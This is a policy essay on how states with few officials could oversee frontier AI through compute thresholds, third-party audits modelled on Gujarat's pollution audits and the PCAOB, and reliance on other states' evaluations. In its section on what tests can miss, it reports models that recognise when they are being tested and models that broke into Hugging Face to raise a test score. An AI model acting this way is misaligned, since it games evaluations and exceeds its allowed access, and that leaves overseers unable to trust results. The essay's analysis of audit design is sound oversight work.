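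Export controls are practical only because so few companies make the chips. Stanford HAI notes that almost all the computing power behind leading AI comes from chips made by one foundry in Taiwan. The United States has influence over that foundry and Nvidia that most countries lack. A small regulator would do better to apply its threshold to developers that operate openly and leave hidden ones to countries that control the supply of chips.

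### A state without data centres

A country with no large data centres can still use a compute threshold, because it can apply its rules to any developer that offers a model there, wherever the model was trained. The EU regulates foreign developers this way and generally requires them to appoint a representative in the EU.

A small country would have no invoices or cloud records to check, so it would have to rely on someone else's count of the compute used to train a model. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A country could apply its rules to any model on that list and ask the developer for the safety documents it has already published in California or sent to Brussels. One or two officials could keep these documents on file for a few dozen models. They could not be sure that a confidential document matched the one Brussels received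 unless the Commission confirmed it.

The country would also have little leverage if a developer refused. Most developers could afford to leave a market that brings in a few million dollars a year. Few would leave over a request for copies of existing documents, since it is easy to meet, but a demand for new tests might lead some to go.

A country that wants to build data centres may have to help enforce compute rules to get the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes supplying the newest chips only to countries that join a scheme for supervising frontier training. The Biden administration tried something similar in January 2025, with a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries unless the buyers met security requirements. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before it took effect. Under such a scheme, a country would need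 officials who could inspect its data centres and assure the exporting state that nobody had moved the chips.

For many poorer countries, though, other AI problems are more pressing than frontier training. Software that rejects a loan application, fakes a politician's voice or turns a photograph of someone into a fake nude can run on a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. A threshold at that level would cost Bangladesh almost nothing to adopt, but its dozen officials would still have to deal with nearly all the AI that Bangladeshis complain about.

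## Can audits make up for missing inspectors?

A state with a dozen officials can have hundreds of firms checked if the law makes each firm hire an auditor. Gujarat, the Indian state that later set up the Surat permit market, has used this method since 1996. Its pollution board had some 20,000 plants to watch and its inspections were not working well, so the state's High Court required a yearly private audit from the plants most likely to pollute.

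### Auditors hired by the polluter

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and sample what the plant put into the air and water. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently making up some of their readings. Officials expected this and gave the reports only a cursory look.

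In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the board on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid every auditor the same 45,000-rupee fee from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

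Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely reported compliance, and many of the false figures were just below the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual gap between one plant's readings and the average. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, because the board saves its harshest penalties for them.

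Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. Their skill and equipment were the same in both, so the problem lay mainly in who hired and paid them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes only as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Any one of them would probably do little alone. An auditor could accept a higher fee and still write whatever the plant wanted. Even with rechecks, auditors would gain from a reputation for leniency if plants could still choose them. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the sampling. A government that copied only the cheapest change would therefore probably not get an 80% improvement.

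Plants usually pay for their own audits, but in the experiment the researchers raised the money for the common pool. At 45,000 rupees for each of the 163 audits in the first year, this came to about 7.3 million rupees, or roughly $150,000. A state could collect that from the plants as a levy. The new system did not solve non-compliance with the audit rule. About 30% of the plants in each group submitted no audit, although the law allowed the board to cut off their water and electricity.

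In a separate part of the study, the researchers hired retired officials to raise the number of state inspections from about two to four per plant each year. According to preliminary results in their report for the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the extra inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall by a measurable amount. Duflo and colleagues think this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. The audits could lead to penalties only because the board could close plants and sometimes did, so better auditing would do less for an AI office that cannot punish anyone.

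### Who checks the accountants?

American companies still choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. Companies that sell shares to the public have needed audited accounts since the 1930s, and for most of that time the accounting profession largely policed itself. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides which firms may audit listed companies, fines them, and inspects their work, much like the rechecks in Gujarat. Three former heads of the SEC also wanted companies to be required to change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not require this or change who pays the auditors.

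The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and the rest every three years. For each audit it reviews, it checks whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Thomson Reuters puts the share of faulty audits among the "Big Four" firms at 12% in 2020 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Auditors of brokerage firms did worse, with faults in 66% of the audits inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

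These rates probably make auditing look worse than it is, because inspectors mostly pick audits that seem risky. A faulty audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, points out that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. That is less reassuring if nobody checks the accounts again, because companies may then never discover their errors.

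The Big Four's deficiency rate then dropped from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. A former observer of the board's work would have expected 14 to 17% from the earlier trend, according to an analysis on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in two years, with 64 audits sampled each time, and a drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. The board's staff also reported improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). But audit regulators around the world found slightly more faults in 2025 than in 2024 (Accounting Today, *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*).

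The CLS Blue Sky Blog analysis suggests, as speculation, that the inspectors became more lenient. The House of Representatives had voted in 2025 to abolish the board, but the Senate took the measure out of the bill. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. It also cut the board's budget by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Canadian Accountant. The law keeps the firms' objections to draft findings secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient. A similar body for AI auditors would face the same difficulty, since a new government can weaken a small overseer without changing the rules for the firms it oversees.

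### What an AI audit can examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a body like the PCAOB for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and so have an interest in the field growing, but they are unusually frank about its limits. They want audits to cover the whole company as well as its products, because a model can cause harm inside the company before its release.

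An auditor can test the model itself, for instance by trying to get it to help with a cyberattack. This takes many queries and preferably a version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal may hide what the model could do. An auditor can also examine the developer's safety process by comparing the company's published policy with internal records, finding out from staff who decided to release a model, and checking whether the company set aside the computing power it had promised for safety work.

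Testing a company's security means trying to break in, which is a crime without the company's permission. One employee of METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception. The two upper levels are not yet technically feasible, so for now a developer determined to mislead its auditors could probably do so. It was harder for a polluter in Gujarat to deceive an engineer who put a probe in the chimney.

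Audit findings can also go out of date within weeks, because a developer may change the model, the software around it or the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would therefore combine occasional deep audits with automatic monitoring and a new review after a major release or a serious incident. A regulator with few staff would then have more reports to read than a yearly audit would produce.

### What the tests can miss

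A test that gets a model to do something proves that the model can do it, but a test that doesn't proves much less. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the public then has a million conversations a day with the model, the dangerous behavior will happen about 100 times a day.

Running more tests helps only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, and METR reviewed it (METR, 2026). According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the evidence about its behaviour. Auditors can look for signs of this awareness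 in the model's written reasoning or internal calculations, but they need deep access.

Models can also cheat on tests. Stan reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to get a better result on a test. An auditor who received only the final score would have misjudged the models' ability and not known about the break-in.

Despite these gaps, auditors can establish quite firmly that a company did not run the tests its policy requires, or that an ordinary attacker could gain access to its models. It is much harder for them to determine whether a model would help a skilled terrorist or deceive its developer in unusual circumstances. A state that receives a passing audit report needs to know which kind of question the auditor was answering.

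### METR inside Anthropic

In the most thorough public example so far, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

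METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI development, which could leave less time to notice and fix dangers. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Even after eleven weeks inside the company, METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

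The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on the removed evidence. That is better than removing evidence without saying so, but readers still have to trust METR, because no other outsider can repeat the work without Anthropic's permission.

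The access was still worth having, because an official who read only the public report could not have known how close the judgment was. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models at the time was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

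In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's evidence on the same subject, which included a staff survey with a small sample, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so a developer will sometimes accept a critical evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes evaluators working in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. Anthropic chose to give this access and could presumably withdraw it.

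Not every assessment is redacted this heavily. Four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a joint assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and the published version left out almost nothing important to the conclusions. The subject may explain the difference. The joint assessment was about whether AI agents might act against the company using them, while the later one touched on how a developer makes progress, which its rivals would want to know.

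### Auditors by 31 December

The American government now wants every leading developer to have an outside auditor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House's accord on AI in September 2026 and agreed to dates in December. Each will form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, and aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance by the same date.

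The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The companies will pick their own auditors, and will hire them before the standards for the controls exist. Letting companies pick their auditors made Gujarat's audits useless, and the accord has no equivalent of the board that now inspects American accountants. It could still do some good, because these companies are under much closer public scrutiny than a textile plant. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no shares in the companies they examine. But whether an auditor reports something damaging will still depend largely on whether the company wants to hear it.

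The European Commission can evaluate a model without the company's invitation, and the company cannot remove evidence from what the Commission sees. The public might still learn no more than it did from METR, because officials have to protect trade secrets. The Commission could hire people who already do this work, and METR lists technical assistance to the European AI Office among its partnerships.

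Hadfield would give private firms an even larger role. In her "regulatory markets", companies compete to provide oversight, and the state focuses on whether they achieve the outcomes it wants. This should bring in money and new methods that a small office could not develop. But competition can also undermine oversight, as it did in Gujarat. Auditors there competed for clients who wanted cheap, favourable reports, and the price of an audit fell below the cost of taking a sample.

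### How many people would the state need?

An illustrative staffing calculation shows the difference between doing audits and checking them. Suppose 12 developers each release four models or major updates a year, 48 in all, and each audit takes 18 person-weeks, for example six people working for three weeks. An official works about 44 weeks, or 220 days, a year.

| What officials do | Work in a year | Full-time staff |
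|---|---|---|
| Audit every release themselves | 48 × 18 = 864 person-weeks | About 20 |
| Recheck one private audit in five | 9.6 × 18 = 173 person-weeks | About 4 |
| Read a compute filing for every release | 48 × 2 = 96 days | Under 1 |

Twenty people would be more than half of the EU's unit for frontier models, which also has to answer companies' questions, follow up incidents and prepare cases. That estimate depends heavily on each audit taking 18 person-weeks. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27, though it studied one question about the company rather than a new model. If each audit took that long, the state would need 30 people to audit every release, or 6 to recheck a fifth. If every audit were as limited as the three-week attack on Anthropic's security systems, 3 people could do them all.

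Private audits change who pays, but somebody still has to employ the other auditors, and developers want to hire the same people. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, an audit costs $180,000, and a levy to cover all 48 audits would come to $720,000 per developer. That is small compared with the tens of millions of dollars it takes to train one frontier model, and the levy could fund a common pool like Gujarat's.

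Rechecking one audit in five may be too little, however. Suppose an auditor finds something damaging and expects to lose the developer as a client if it reports the finding. If it hides the finding, there is a one-in-five chance that a recheck exposes the lie and the state strikes the auditor off, in which case it loses all its clients. An auditor with ten clients would lose two on average by lying, so it does better to report the finding. But if three auditors share 12 developers equally, each has only four clients and would lose 0.8 of a client on average by lying, which is less than the one it would lose by being honest.

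The state could then recheck one audit in three, which would take six or seven people. Or it could assign the auditors itself, so that an honest auditor would not risk losing a client and occasional rechecks should be enough. The second option is cheaper, but developers would have to let auditors they did not choose into their offices.

Auditors also have to believe they could be struck off. Since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four firms have audited most large American companies, and their clients now make up about 80% of the stock market's value. A regulator would be reluctant to close one of those firms, and would be even more reluctant to close an AI auditor if there were only three competent ones.

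Rechecks are also more difficult for AI than for chimneys. The second auditor needs the same access and the same version of the model, so developers would have to keep a copy of what the first auditor examined, along with its instructions and safeguards. Even then, two honest experts may disagree about what the test results mean. Officials should probably concentrate on checking what can be repeated, such as whether the first auditor ran the tests it reported and got the results it wrote down.

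### Audits against thresholds

A compute threshold costs the state far less than audits do, and tells it far less.

| | Compute threshold | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| State staff for 48 releases a year | Under 1 | About 20, or 4 if officials only recheck |
| What officials learn | Roughly how capable the model is likely to be | What the model did in tests, and how the developer runs its safety work |
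| Typical mistake | Missing a strong model that was cheap to train | Missing an ability or a habit that the tests did not bring out |
| Easiest way round it | Training on a stronger model's outputs | Picking a lenient auditor, or limiting what it sees |
| Earliest use | Before training | Before training for security, afterwards for the model itself |

Audits and thresholds fail in different ways, which is a reason to use them together. A developer can get under a threshold by changing how it trains its models. The threshold alone won't reveal this, but an auditor may notice it, if one has been sent. A lenient auditor can approve a dangerous model, but cannot change the number of chips that an electricity company or cloud provider saw running.

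If the threshold decides only who must file, officials can choose which releases to audit. With 48 filings and, on average, one audit per developer a year, the office would need about five people instead of 20. Choosing at random has an advantage over auditing every January, since a developer that doesn't know which release officials will pick has to prepare all four releases properly. The office can also use filings to time its audits. It needs to check security before a long training run produces something worth stealing, and the notice the EU requires arrives at about the right time.

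A poor threshold does more harm in this arrangement than in a register. A developer wrongly asked to file loses a few days to paperwork, but auditing the wrong developer uses 18 weeks of scarce expertise. Brundage and colleagues avoid a fixed number by counting a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition keeps up with progress, but somebody has to judge performance before the list exists.

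Some of the models that fall below a threshold are the easiest to test. Anyone can download an open model such as DeepSeek's and examine it without permission, so an office could set aside a few person-weeks a year to test strong open models below the threshold. Testing wouldn't show how the developer protects its unreleased work, but a published model no longer needs protection from theft.

### Using another state's audit

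Most countries will never have 20 people able to audit a frontier model, or even four. They might not need their own auditors if they could use reliance, the practice that lets small medicines regulators approve a drug based on another regulator's review. Accounting already has something similar. The American audit board inspects foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and it published 48 reports on Canadian firms in five years, according to Canadian Accountant. Audit regulators also pool their findings through an international forum, so they can tell that faults rose slightly worldwide in 2025.

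If Congress had abolished the American board, Canada would still have had its own overseer, but a country that relied on that board alone would have lost its inspections because of a vote in which it had no part.

For AI, the harder problem is confidentiality. METR's unredacted evidence is valuable because few people have seen it, and a developer may reasonably fear that a file shared with 40 governments will leak from one of them. But a small state can rely on a summary instead, as long as it states which version of the model the evaluator tested, what the tests were, whether the results met a stated standard, and what the evaluator was not allowed to see. METR's terms already allow it to report that last item, since it can disclose that redactions affected its findings. Developers would have little reason to refuse such a summary.

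The small state would still be relying on tests that reflect another government's priorities. American agencies mainly want to know whether a model could help someone attack the United States, and a test in English may reveal little about how the model responds to people who write to it in Bengali or Kinyarwanda. Safeguards can be weaker in languages that developers test less. Local officials can check the safeguards in their own languages at low cost with a question test like China's.

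Shared evaluations would also spread mistakes. If every country relied on one institute and it missed a danger, no one else would be checking for it, much as investors before 2008 relied on the same few rating agencies. Two evaluators with different methods would reduce the risk, and a small state can insist on seeing both evaluations where both exist.

No foreign institute will examine the software that a bank in Dhaka uses to refuse loans. The Gujarat design suits a poor country rather well for that kind of system. The state could charge lenders a levy, choose auditors at random, and pay university departments to repeat a fifth of the tests. It could do this with few officials, as long as one of them had the power to stop a lender from using a system that failed.
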